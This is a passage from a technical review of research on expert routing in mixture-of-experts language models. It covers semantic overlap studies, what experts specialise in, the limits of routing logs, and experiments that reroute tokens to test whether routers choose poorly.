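*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing look-alike inputs. It compared how models route the same word in two sentences, sometimes with the same meaning and sometimes with different ones. For example, "carry" has different meanings in a sentence about camping gear and in "sound carries well over water". A router that followed only the word would route both uses the same way.

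The researchers took 1,000 such pairs from a standard dataset called WiC and asked six models to define the word in its context. They then counted the experts that the two sentences shared at each layer. Since two random selections also share some experts, they corrected for chance:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here o is the number of shared experts, and the router selects k experts out of N. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 out of 256, so two random selections would share 0.25 experts on average. If two sentences share five experts, the score is 0.61.

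All six models (two each from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families) had significantly higher overlap when the word kept its meaning. The difference was generally largest in the middle layers and tended to grow with model size. But it was small: averaged over layers, it was at most about 0.06, which is about half an expert out of eight in DeepSeek-R1 or a tenth of an expert out of two in Mixtral. Overlap scores were mostly above 0.4 even when the meanings differed.

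In a second test, Olson and colleagues replaced one word and kept the rest of the sentence the same. They changed "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" to "splendid", which means nearly the same, or to "notable", which doesn't. In all six models, the route for the original word overlapped more with the route for the equivalent word than with the route for the other replacement.

These results show that routers do not follow surface vocabulary alone, since meaning has some effect. They are still compatible with the weaker version of that claim, which Mars's theory depends on, because most of a word's route stays the same when its meaning changes. But the experts used for both meanings may handle something both require, such as grammar, so a stable route is not necessarily a mistake.

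Meaning may not explain the whole difference, because two sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to be about similar things. *MoME* (2026) made a similar comparison in a model that selects stored memory entries instead of experts. It points out that only 81 of the dataset's target words had both same-sense and different-sense pairs, so the comparison is partly between different words.

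Olson and colleagues did not report whether the models defined the words correctly. A test of misrouting would need cases where a model got the definition wrong. For example, if a model defined "carries" as "transports" in the sentence about sound, a researcher could check whether its route was closer than usual to the routes for sentences about camping gear.

### How far the route depends on the token

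The idea that routers mostly follow individual tokens comes largely from a 2024 study of OpenMoE, an early family of open MoE models whose developers described the routing as "context-independent". *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues, 2026) notes that this analysis reported results for only one layer and did not check whether the same token took the same route in different contexts.

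Hayashi and colleagues ran that check on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts per token at each of its 40 layers. The model wrote 851 complete programs for the same sorting task. The researchers grouped programs that compiled to identical instructions, aligned the programs and compared routes at matching positions. The table shows the average similarities as the approximate number of experts shared, out of eight. Random routes would share about 0.25 experts on average.

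| Layer, numbered from 0 | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 38 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

The token largely determines the route at the first layer. Context matters more by the middle layers, so the same token is sent to fewer of the same experts in different programs, and different tokens share more experts. The token still has more influence than context at every layer. All the programs came from one prompt, so their contexts were much more alike than a question about fishing and one about computer networks.

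*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) reports the same pattern for the word "apple" in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The word's routes in everyday text and in computer code were similar at the first layer and diverged in later layers. The paper suggests that OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model was not trained enough.

Following a token through several layers can reveal more than looking at a single layer. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) recorded the highest-scoring expert at each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B for 500 colons. Some colons introduced a list or explanation, some separated hours from minutes, and others marked a data type in Python code. Colons took visibly different paths depending on which of these uses they had. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that shared a path through nine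 middle layers often had related meanings in different languages, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents.

These paths are a promising way to look for wrong choices, because the colon in a time such as 3:30 would stand out if it followed the usual path for Python code. Ye and colleagues did not look for such cases or connect the paths to errors. Part of the coherence among tokens that share a path may also come from how specific the path is. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers, so tokens that match at all nine are likely to be similar in some way.

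Ye and colleagues also found that, in the middle layers, the part of a token's vector that affects routing contains little information about the token's identity. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, still trained a network to reconstruct text from expert selections alone, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. These findings can both be true because a whole log includes the early and late layers, where token identity does affect routing, and because neighbouring tokens help with the reconstruction.

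*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) found that the scores in a few of Qwen3-30B-A3B's routers indicate what kind of reasoning the model is doing, beyond what the surface wording reveals. These scores also cover experts the router did not select, so an ordinary log of selected experts may contain less of this information.

### What experts specialise in

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few experts receive much of the routing weight on every subject. This would make a routing log harder to interpret than if each expert handled one subject. The study grouped the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine areas such as mathematics, law and biology, and ranked experts by their average routing weight. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two areas shared an average of about seven of their top eight experts. Across three models, groups of two to five experts received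 up to 70.5% of the routing weight in a layer. Words such as "the" and "which" repeatedly activated these experts, while technical terms activated many others.

The researchers usually recorded the route only at the last token of each question. If the questions all ended with the same word, such as "Answer:", much of the overlap could come from that word. Suppressing the common experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, so these experts clearly matter. The researchers did not suppress random experts for comparison, and the result doesn't show what the common experts do.

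Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts perform narrow tasks, which may occur in more than one subject. One expert in OLMoE, a small open model, helps close brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Another, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, responds to the administrative geography of Iran. To label an expert, the researchers collected the 20 passages in which it changed a token's vector most and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. A language model then used the label to distinguish passages that activated the expert from passages that activated others. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1.

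Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written to fit their labels. For an expert that completes idioms, the sentence might contain "the elephant in the room", and the expert should promote "room" after "the". The router selected the expert in most cases, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance, since OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per token. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out in 80% of cases, which is below the 87.5% expected by chance. The labels therefore predict when an expert runs, at least for clear examples. They calculated each expert's direct contribution to the expected word but did not remove the expert to see whether the prediction changed.

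Labels based on an expert's strongest examples could miss most of what it does. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde propose in *RouterInterp* (2026) that each expert has several unrelated specialisms. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert, then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random features fell into about 16.6 groups, while the features of an expert with only one subject should all fall into one. One expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

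Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such combinations. First, subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, much as features can share a dimension in superposition. Second, training usually rewards a router for spreading tokens evenly over the experts, so if a batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts.

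They then wrote a description of each expert based on its features and compared these with descriptions from other methods. A language model used each description to predict whether that expert had run on a passage. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting that the expert ran | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
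| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues' method scores much lower here than in their own study, but the tests differed. Their study used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always predicting "yes" would score 0.67, and it drew the positive examples from passages where the expert was most active. The test by Lasy and colleagues is closer to how someone would use a routing log, where most selections are unremarkable. Even the best descriptions leave many of those selections unexplained.

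The two accounts disagree partly about what counts as one specialism, so they conflict less than they appear to. For example, closing a bracket is the same operation in a physics paper as in a biology paper, though the subjects differ. Lasy and colleagues grouped features by the meaning of their descriptions, which could separate inputs that need the same processing. They leave open whether experts group inputs by content or by the processing they need. The answer matters a great deal for claims that a model used the wrong circuit. If "net" in a fishing question went to an expert that also handles computer networks, that would be a mistake only if the two uses needed different processing from that expert.

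### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

An expert that handles a mix of subjects could still contain neurons that serve particular ones. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured each neuron's contribution in six models by combining its activation, the strength of its effect on the output and the weight the router gave its expert. For each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%.

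Neurons listed for only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts. For a typical kind, 13–23% of a layer's experts contained 66–83% of these neurons. The router also tended to use those experts more for that kind of text, although they also processed other kinds. This helps explain why some researchers find specialised experts and others don't.

A model can also route an input to the right expert and still run the wrong computation. Suppose one expert has neurons for both fishing and networking. A fishing question that looks like a networking question could activate the networking neurons by mistake, and the log would list the same expert as it would for a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found a related mismatch during OLMoE's training. Over some intervals, no more than 5% of the routing load moved between experts, but the ranking of the most important neurons changed considerably.

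The researchers also found that multiple-choice questions and texts for the model to continue shared only about 35% of their leading neurons, even on the same subject or in the same language. Someone looking for misrouted questions would therefore have to compare prompts in the same format, because a change of format could otherwise account for the difference.

### Why similar routes are hard to interpret

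Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain specialisation without assuming that routers recognise subjects. A router multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix W to get its scores, so the scores of two tokens with vectors x and y differ by W(x − y). The length of this difference is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between x and y. Tokens with nearly the same vector therefore get nearly the same scores, and usually the same experts. The researchers confirmed this relationship in five models, using a tighter limit that accounts for the directions in which real vectors vary.

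Two inputs can take the same route even when their vectors are very different, because a vector typically has thousands of numbers and the router reduces it to at most a few hundred scores. If a fishing question and a networking question took the same route, the model might have confused them, or it might have represented the difference in a direction that the router ignores.

Their other experiments show how misleading a comparison of routes can be:

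- **Solutions to the same problem.** The researchers examined solutions that 60 models had written for 30 competition mathematics problems, and compared the experts used most in three MoE models. Solutions by two different models to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts. This was no more than two solutions to different problems by the same model shared. The way a solution is written may affect its route as much as the problem does.
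- **Prompts and answers.** In Ling-mini, pairs of prompts that asked for different things used nearly identical experts. Once the model began to answer, some pairs stayed similar and others diverged, and the routes during the prompt did not predict which would happen.
- **Unrelated texts.** In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used the same experts while the model was processing the text. The routes separated as the model answered the exam question.

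The last result seems to depend partly on the model and the prompt format. It weakened when the researchers removed gpt-oss-20b's chat formatting, and they found no comparable effect in a model not trained in extended reasoning. They suggest that the last layers were preparing the standard opening of a response, which is the same for many prompts. An analyst who saw only those layers might conclude that the model had mistaken one subject for another.

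The same study is relevant to Mars's suggestion that low scores for every expert could reveal a missing circuit. Shuffling or reversing the tokens in ordinary text made the routers less confident, as measured by the probability of the top expert. Look-alike inputs are harder to detect this way because their wording is normal, so a router could be very confident about "net" and "load" in the fishing question.

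### Routes across languages

Translations allow almost the opposite test, since they change the wording but keep the meaning. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how four MoE models route English sentences and their translations into 12 languages. They averaged the routing weights over all tokens in each sentence, then measured the difference between the English version and each translation. Routes differed most in the first and last layers and least in the middle, which suggests that the middle layers process meaning in ways that languages share. The pattern was less consistent in OLMoE, a model trained mainly on English.

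The models better understood texts in languages whose middle-layer routes were closer to the English ones. In OLMoE, the correlation between routing difference from English and reading accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in every middle layer. In GPT-OSS-20B it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. For Bambara, a West African language in which the models' answers were close to random, routes stayed far from the English ones throughout.

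This could mean that the router sends Bambara to the wrong experts when suitable ones exist. But if a model has learned too little Bambara to understand a sentence, its vectors for that sentence will not resemble the English ones, and the different routes will result from that. A wrong state earlier in the network or a missing circuit could produce the same log. More training text in a language could also improve both its routing and the model's accuracy in reading it.

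To test whether routing affects accuracy, Bandarkar and colleagues biased the middle-layer routers towards experts that the models use for the same kind of task in English. This raised average accuracy in other languages by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points. On mathematics, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from 76.4% to 78.0%, compared with 95.2% for English without the change. Routing therefore contributes to the gap with English, but the change closed less than a tenth of that gap.

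They also looked for experts that specialise in languages or tasks. They counted an expert as a mathematics expert, for example, if the share of tokens it processed was at least 30 percentage points higher in mathematical text than in general English text. No expert met this standard both for a language other than English and for mathematics or medicine. The threshold is strict, so an expert with a moderate preference for both would not count.

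The share of experts that favour one language varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing for Hebrew and English and found that 56.2% of experts in a Qwen model favoured one language, against about a quarter in an Nvidia Nemotron model. A description of what experts do in one model may therefore not apply to another.

### What a routing log leaves out

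A list of selected experts does not show how much each one contributed. Herbst and colleagues point out that the router may select an expert whose output is close to zero. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.30 and an output of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.05 and an output of length 4. Their contributions have lengths of 0.03 and 0.20, so the expert with the smaller weight changes the token's vector almost seven times as much.

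The log also omits the attention heads and the shared experts that many MoE models have, all of which run for every token regardless of routing. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has one shared expert in each MoE layer, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two. If a shared expert processed "load" as network traffic, the routing data would not show it.

Even a complete record of the experts would be hard to divide into circuits. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 384 experts for each token, 8 at each of 48 layers, so a 20-token question produces 7,680 selections. A circuit may use only a few neurons in each of many experts, and the same expert may belong to several circuits. Olson and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 routed a group of words related to "hypothesis" to a consistent set of experts. But two of those experts, numbers 11 and 15, were also among the five most common for nine of the ten words in a group that included "formatted"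 and "UUID", a type of computer identifier. A researcher who saw expert 11 in a log could not tell from that alone which of these groups the model was processing.

An unusual route can also result from an error earlier in the network. If attention heads in layer 10 copied the wrong information into a token's vector, the router in layer 11 might select networking experts because the vector resembled those for networking questions. The log would record the unusual experts but not the attention heads that caused the error.

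## Experiments that change the routing

Researchers test whether a router could have chosen better by sending the same input through different experts. They usually leave the experts' weights unchanged, so any improvement comes from abilities the model already had.

### Alternative routes for the same token

Yoon and colleagues used this approach to check how well trained routers choose. Their main experiment had four steps:

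1. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote solutions to 100 difficult competition mathematics problems, and the researchers kept one correct solution for each.
2. For each token, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores in the final layer, added random noise to the scores and selected the top eight. They repeated this to get 32 alternative routes.
3. They ran the layer with the standard route and with each alternative, and recorded the probability of the solution's actual next token.
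4. They grouped the tokens by their average probability over the 32 alternatives.

The table gives the results in per cent.

| | Confident tokens (average above 90) | Ambiguous tokens (above 50, up to 90) | Fragile tokens (50 or below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 78.7 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
| Probability with the standard route | 99.6 | 77.9 | 40.2 |
| Probability with the best of the 33 routes | 99.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 |
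| How often the standard route was best | 51.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| How often it was in the top ten | 80.5 | 26.5 | 36.7 |

The choice of route hardly matters for confident tokens, but for fragile tokens the best route raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points. The gain was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and a middle layer (12.8 points), where later layers can still compensate for a poor choice.

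Results from single layers can't simply be added together, because replacing an expert in one layer can change which experts later layers select. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of replacing experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B one at a time and in combination. Adding up the individual effects identified only 69% of the five most influential combinations.

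Yoon and colleagues also found gaps on fragile tokens in three other models. These figures are also in per cent and are for each model's final layer.

| Model | Share of tokens that were fragile | Standard route | Best route | Standard route was best | Standard route in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8 | 26.2 | 38.1 | 1.8 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9 | 42.6 | 67.5 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
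| OLMoE | 14.8 | 57.3 | 78.1 | 6.4 | 59.0 |

All the solutions were correct, so a fragile token is one that the model found hard to predict, not one that it got wrong. Some fragile tokens may not have been difficult steps in the mathematics. For example, if a solution used "So" where "Thus" would have worked equally well, a route that favoured "So" would count as better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the model had chosen a token by luck.

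### How much of the gap could be chance

The best of 33 routes will usually beat a typical one even if nothing is wrong with the router. Suppose the probabilities for a token followed a bell curve with an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of 33 would typically be about 61%, and its gap from the average would be as large as the gap in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Yoon and colleagues do not report how widely the probabilities varied, so this calculation shows only that chance could produce such a gap.

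The better route exists, and running it again on that token would give the same improvement. But the researchers identified it using the next token, which a router doesn't have. The router could have chosen the better route only if something in the current token's vector indicated that it would work better.

The rankings don't show that the router chose badly either. A route picked at random from the 33 would be the best about 3% of the time and in the top ten about 30% of the time. On fragile tokens, the standard route was best only 0.8% of the time but in the top ten 36.7% of the time, as expected for a route near the middle of the samples. This pattern is likely because each alternative is a random variation on the router's scores, so some will do much better than the standard route and others much worse. If the standard route was also the worst of the 33 on only about 0.8% of fragile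 tokens, its low rate of being best would be little evidence of the quality of the router's choices.

A middling route is still a poor result for a trained router, because it means that choosing by the highest scores worked no better than choosing by noisy versions of them. OLMoE's router did better than random sampling, even on the fragile tokens, where Yoon and colleagues consider routers uninformative. Its standard route averaged 57.3% on these tokens, while the alternatives averaged at most 50% by definition.

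### Why training might not find a better route

The layer's output is h = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x), where the sum covers only the selected experts. Yoon and colleagues conclude from this that there is no feedback about the unselected experts.

Raising the score sⱼ of a selected expert increases its weight at a rate of gⱼ(1 − gⱼ) and reduces each other weight gᵢ at a rate of gᵢgⱼ. Together, these changes move the output towards what expert j computes:

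∂h/∂sⱼ = gⱼ(Eⱼ(x) − h)

If C is the loss on the next token, its gradient is therefore

∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ (∂C/∂h) · (Eⱼ(x) − h), for a selected expert

∂C/∂sⱼ = 0, for an unselected expert

For example, suppose each expert outputs a single number and the loss falls by 1 for every unit that h rises. Two selected experts with scores of 3 and 2 have weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs are 1 and 0, h is about 0.73. The gradients for their scores are about −0.20 and +0.20, so training raises the first score and lowers the second. A third expert with a score of 1.9 and an output of 5 would reduce the loss much more, but the gradient for its score is zero because it did not run.

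The third expert may still be selected later. Training could push the second expert's score below 1.9, or other tokens could change the router's weights and raise the third expert's score. Neither change would come from comparing the experts on this token.

Whether the gradient is zero depends on how a model calculates the experts' weights. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, point out that OLMoE does not rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to one. If the weights come from a softmax over all the experts, raising an unselected expert's score slightly shrinks every selected weight, so the gradient for that score is usually not zero. But the gradient doesn't depend on what the unselected expert would have computed, so Yoon and colleagues' main point holds.

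The usual pressure to spread tokens evenly, called load balancing, does not fill this gap. A common version adds this penalty to the loss:

R = λN Σᵢ fᵢp̄ᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of selections that went to expert i, and p̄ᵢ is the average probability the router gave it. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For one token in a batch of T, the gradient is

∂R/∂sⱼ = (λN/T) pⱼ(fⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ)

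where pᵢ is the router's probability for expert i on that token. Training lowers an expert's score if it is busier than the weighted average and raises it if it is less busy. This can give neglected experts more tokens to learn from, but neither the expert's output nor the prediction error appears in the formula. The penalty could therefore push a token towards an expert that is idle but useless for it.

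The argument explains how a poor route could survive training, but not how often that happens or why the chosen experts would be ones that serve a similar-looking task, as Mars's theory requires. A router may not have to find the best route, because experts can learn to handle whatever tokens they receive. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models with different routing methods. Even fixed random routes raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about 1 to 2 points from a standard router's 32.76. Perplexity is averaged over ordinary text, however, so it could hide larger losses on a few difficult tokens.

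### Retraining one router

Yoon and colleagues' best answer to the chance objection is an experiment in which the router had to choose experts without access to the next token. They retrained only the final layer's router, which contains less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, on about 2,200 correct solutions. Whenever the model gave the next token a probability below about 90%, they sampled alternative routes. If the best alternative beat the current route, they raised the scores of experts found only in the better route and lowered the scores of experts found only in the current one.

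The next test gave Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B 90 competition problems, with 160 attempts at each. The measure was pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. The retrained models did slightly better than the originals at most values of K, and the 95% confidence bands did not overlap over part of the range. Only one router had changed, so the existing experts must have been capable of solving some problems more often than they did under the original routing.

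The gain is too small to show that most of the 20-point gap was avoidable. The confidence bands cover random variation between attempts but not the choice of problems, which matters with only 90 problems. Pass@K can also rise because a model's attempts become more varied, even if its usual answer doesn't improve. Yoon and colleagues do not report a control in which they trained the router towards randomly chosen routes.

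Their measurements on fixed text make the result harder to interpret. They compared the old and new routers on the same solutions, written by the original model. On fragile tokens, the new router's route was the best of the 33 more often (1.9% of the time, up from 0.6%), but the average probability of the next token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The two sets of fragile tokens differed, because changing the router also changed the alternative routes used to decide which tokens were fragile. Across all tokens, the average probability works out to about 89.6% with the old router and 89.8% with the new one.

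Retraining therefore improved problem-solving a little but did not close the gap it was meant to address. The best routes may have done well mostly by chance, or a router that only multiplies a vector by a matrix may be too simple to predict them. A stronger test would be to train a more capable router and check whether it chose better routes on new text.

### The same problem as text and as an image

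In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) changed a problem's appearance while keeping its content. They gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B 500 mathematics problems as text and as pictures of that text. The model answered 92.8% correctly as text. With pictures, it answered 89.0% correctly in a printed font, 88.2% in a handwriting font, and 87.4% in the handwriting font on a grid.

Misreading explains only part of the difference. Depending on the image version, the model solved 22 to 29 problems as text but failed them as images. Another language model classified 68–73% of these failures as reasoning errors. Some may have been random variation, since a few problems changed from wrong to right. There were three of these in the printed version, where 22 problems changed from right to wrong but the number solved fell by only 19.

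The researchers then compared how often the model used each expert for the text and image versions of a prompt. The routes differed most in the early and final layers, but by about the same amount for all three image versions. In the middle layers, the routes differed more for image versions with lower accuracy. The experts used most for mathematics were also concentrated in these layers. Xu and colleagues propose "routing distraction", in which an image causes the router to underuse the experts needed for reasoning.

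This correlation is based on three image versions. Three unrelated values would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and neighbouring versions differed by only four correct answers out of 500. A more complicated image might also change the routes and make reasoning harder without one causing the other. The route comparison covers only the prompt tokens, but the model does much of its reasoning while writing the answer.

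A better test is whether changing the routes improves the answers. Xu and colleagues defined a subject's experts as those the model selected at least 30 percentage points more often on text about that subject than on general text. They then raised these experts' scores by a fraction of the spread of scores in each layer. As a control, they did the same for an equal number of random experts. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of mathematics and science with images.

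| Model | Unchanged | Random experts boosted | Subject experts boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-16B-A3B | 28.65 | 27.84 | 31.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 59.24 | 56.25 | 60.72 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.93 | 47.14 | 49.10 |

The largest gain from this method was 3.17 percentage points, for Kimi-VL on MathVerse, a test with geometric figures and graphs. On the problems in the handwriting font, Qwen3-VL improved from 88.20% to 89.42%, which closed about a quarter of the gap to its accuracy on text. Choosing suitable experts mattered, because when the researchers identified experts for MathVerse from simple arithmetic problems instead, Qwen3-VL gained 0.25 points rather than 1.91, and Llama 4 Scout lost about one point.

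Some of the reported gain may come from choosing favourable settings, because the researchers compared different layers on the same six tests. The smaller tests are also imprecise. Qwen3-VL's 2.15-point gain in chemistry is only two more correct answers out of 93.

It is less clear that boosting these experts corrected a fault caused by the images. On MathVerse, Qwen3-VL scored higher with images (69.29%) than on the text-only version (67.26%), which omits some information from the figures. Boosting the experts still helped, so the gain did not depend on the model doing worse with images. Testing whether the benefit is specific to images would require boosting the same experts on the text problems too.

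The experiment also can't easily distinguish using the wrong circuit from activating the right one too weakly. Amplifying the right components normally tests for weak activation, but a router selects a fixed number of experts, so adding one removes another. One could instead run an extra expert without removing any, then separately remove the suspected wrong experts. A missing circuit is unlikely if the model solves the same problem when it is presented as text.

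It is harder to rule out that the router receives a wrong state. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL a picture of a digit followed by a sum such as "+ 2 =". They subtracted that digit's text vector from the image's vectors and added the vector for another digit. When they did this in layers 8 to 42, the answer changed to match the new digit more than 90% of the time. The model therefore represents simple digits similarly in images and text, but it might represent a complicated formula differently and so give the router the wrong information.

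### Rerouting with solved examples

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *C3PO*, used similar questions to find better routes while a model was running. For each test question, they found three similar ones that the model had answered correctly, adjusted the routing weights to lower the loss on those three, and then used the adjusted weights for the test question. The method worked best when they changed only the last token's weights in the last five layers.

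Across six benchmarks, C3PO raised OLMoE's average accuracy from 69.9% to 79.2% and DeepSeekMoE's from 66.4% to 74.4%. The researchers also optimised the weights using the correct answer to each test question, which gave upper bounds of 85.2% and 80.8%. C3PO closed about 61% of the gap between the starting accuracy and the upper bound for OLMoE, and 56% for DeepSeekMoE. The researchers write that C3PO captured around 93% of the upper bound, a figure they get by dividing its final accuracy by the upper bound.

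The upper bound comes from an optimiser that has the answer and can search for any combination of routing weights that produces it, whether or not those experts perform a suitable computation. It therefore doesn't estimate how many questions the router sent to the wrong experts. The practical version doesn't use the test question's answer, but it does use the answers to similar questions. Putting similar solved questions in the prompt raised OLMoE's accuracy to 73.7% without changing the routing method, so part of C3PO's gain may come from the information in those examples. The main comparison also has no control with equally large random changes to the routing weights.

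*R2-T2* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) had earlier applied the method to two models that combine several ways of processing an image. On MMBench, a test of visual understanding, the method raised MoVA's score from 74.3% to 81.2% and MoAI's from 79.3% to 85.2%. When the method had access to the correct answers, the scores were 87.6% and 92.1%. The paper states that the method captured 70–80% of the possible improvement, but its results imply about 35–61%, depending on the model and test.

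R2-T2 is useful for testing the wrong-circuit explanation because MoAI's designers gave its experts different functions. In one example, the model had to say where a chair was in relation to a tennis racket. It relied most on an expert that matches visual features with language and answered incorrectly. R2-T2 shifted the largest weight to an expert that uses features from other vision systems, including object detection, and the answer became correct. This comes close to showing that the model used the wrong expert and had a better one available. But the example was selected, and because R2-T2 changed the whole set of expert weights, it doesn't show whether the first expert caused the error or the second had too little weight.

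Rerouting can also work without solved examples. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) adjusts routes during writing, using only the text the model is processing. In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) propose that routers favour common patterns and underuse experts that hold rare facts. They measured how much removing each expert increased the loss on difficult tokens, then slightly raised the scores of the most important experts. They also moved some computation to layers that seemed to hold more knowledge. Accuracy on three tests of factual knowledge rose by an average of 3.1% with the same total number of experts.

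That gain is only indirect evidence of neglected specialists. Each expert's importance score is the same for every question, so the method cannot identify which expert has the fact needed to answer a particular one. Tokens may also be hard to predict for reasons other than rare facts, for example because several words would fit.

### Forcing a token onto another task's route

Athmaram and colleagues caused an error by changing the route, the reverse of these repairs. They built on Ye and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-30B-A3B routes colons differently in clock times and in Python code. For each layer, they found the expert that most often ranked first for colons in clock times. They then raised that expert's score while the model processed a colon in code and while it wrote the text that followed.

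Normally, the model continued the text with a Python data type. On the clock-time path, digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2% of the characters it wrote, compared with 1.8% on a path of random experts. The text and the experts' weights were unchanged, so the difference must have come from which experts were selected and how much each contributed to the output. However, the model wrote strings such as "188108824081" rather than valid times, so the path was not a working clock-time circuit.

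Forcing the path for only the first new token was enough to raise the share of digits to 21%, and forcing it for the first four tokens raised it to 60%. Once the model has written a digit, that digit becomes part of the context and makes another one more likely. The effects of a natural routing error could persist in the same way, even if later routing were normal.

Paths associated with topics had a weaker effect. The researchers built a path from Chinese words about religion and used it on neutral English prompts. English religious words became about seven times as likely as on a random path, but their probability was still only 0.83%, and the model's text hardly changed. A path associated with money also changed probabilities without making the text about money. So choosing experts that usually handle a topic may not be enough to make a model answer a question about it.

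The researchers had to intervene strongly to produce these effects. The router normally gave its top-ranked expert about 42% of the routing weight in a layer, while the intervention gave the chosen experts about 96%. At a setting close to the normal weight, the religion experts still made religious words about 3.5 times as likely as in the unchanged model, but the effect was not statistically significant on a second list of words. Removing one expert that the router had selected had no reliable effect specific to that expert's subject. The colon experiment shows that the wrong experts can produce the wrong kind of output, but not that routers select the wrong experts without intervention.

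Even when a change of route moves the answer in the expected direction, the new route may not have supplied the relevant information. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) tested this with 290 pairs of solutions, one correct and one containing an error. Nine MoE models judged whether a particular step was correct, and the researchers replaced the router's scores on one solution with those from the other. When they did this in every MoE layer, all nine models' judgments shifted on average towards the label of the solution that supplied the scores, and shifted more than they did under random changes of the same size.

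A disruption that only made the models less certain could have the same effect. Suppose a model's score for "incorrect" minus its score for "correct" is −2 on the correct solution and +2 on the erroneous one. If swapping the routes halves both differences, they become −1 and +1. Both have moved towards the opposite label, even though the new routes carried no information about correctness.

Du and colleagues kept one solution fixed and compared the effects of router scores taken from correct and erroneous steps in another problem. When they changed the scores in every MoE layer, only GPT-OSS-20B showed a reliable difference in the expected direction. The test was able to detect differences, since eight of the nine models showed a reliable one when the researchers instead replaced the token's vector after a single MoE layer. Studies that reroute a model should make a similar comparison before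 concluding that the new experts contributed a specific ability.

### A routing test for look-alike inputs

None of these studies changes an input's task while keeping its appearance the same. Yoon and colleagues compared tokens of different difficulty, while Xu and colleagues changed a problem's appearance and kept its task the same. C3PO and R2-T2 used ordinary benchmarks, where errors have many causes. Athmaram and colleagues kept both the text and the task fixed and changed only the route.

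The altered puzzles described earlier would provide the missing comparison. A researcher could choose an altered puzzle that an MoE model answers with the original solution, and a version of the same puzzle in a different setting that the model solves. If resemblance to the famous original misdirected the router, the model should route the failed puzzle more like the original than like the version it solved. The prompts should be similar in length and format, and the comparison should focus on the tokens where the model begins to follow the wrong method.

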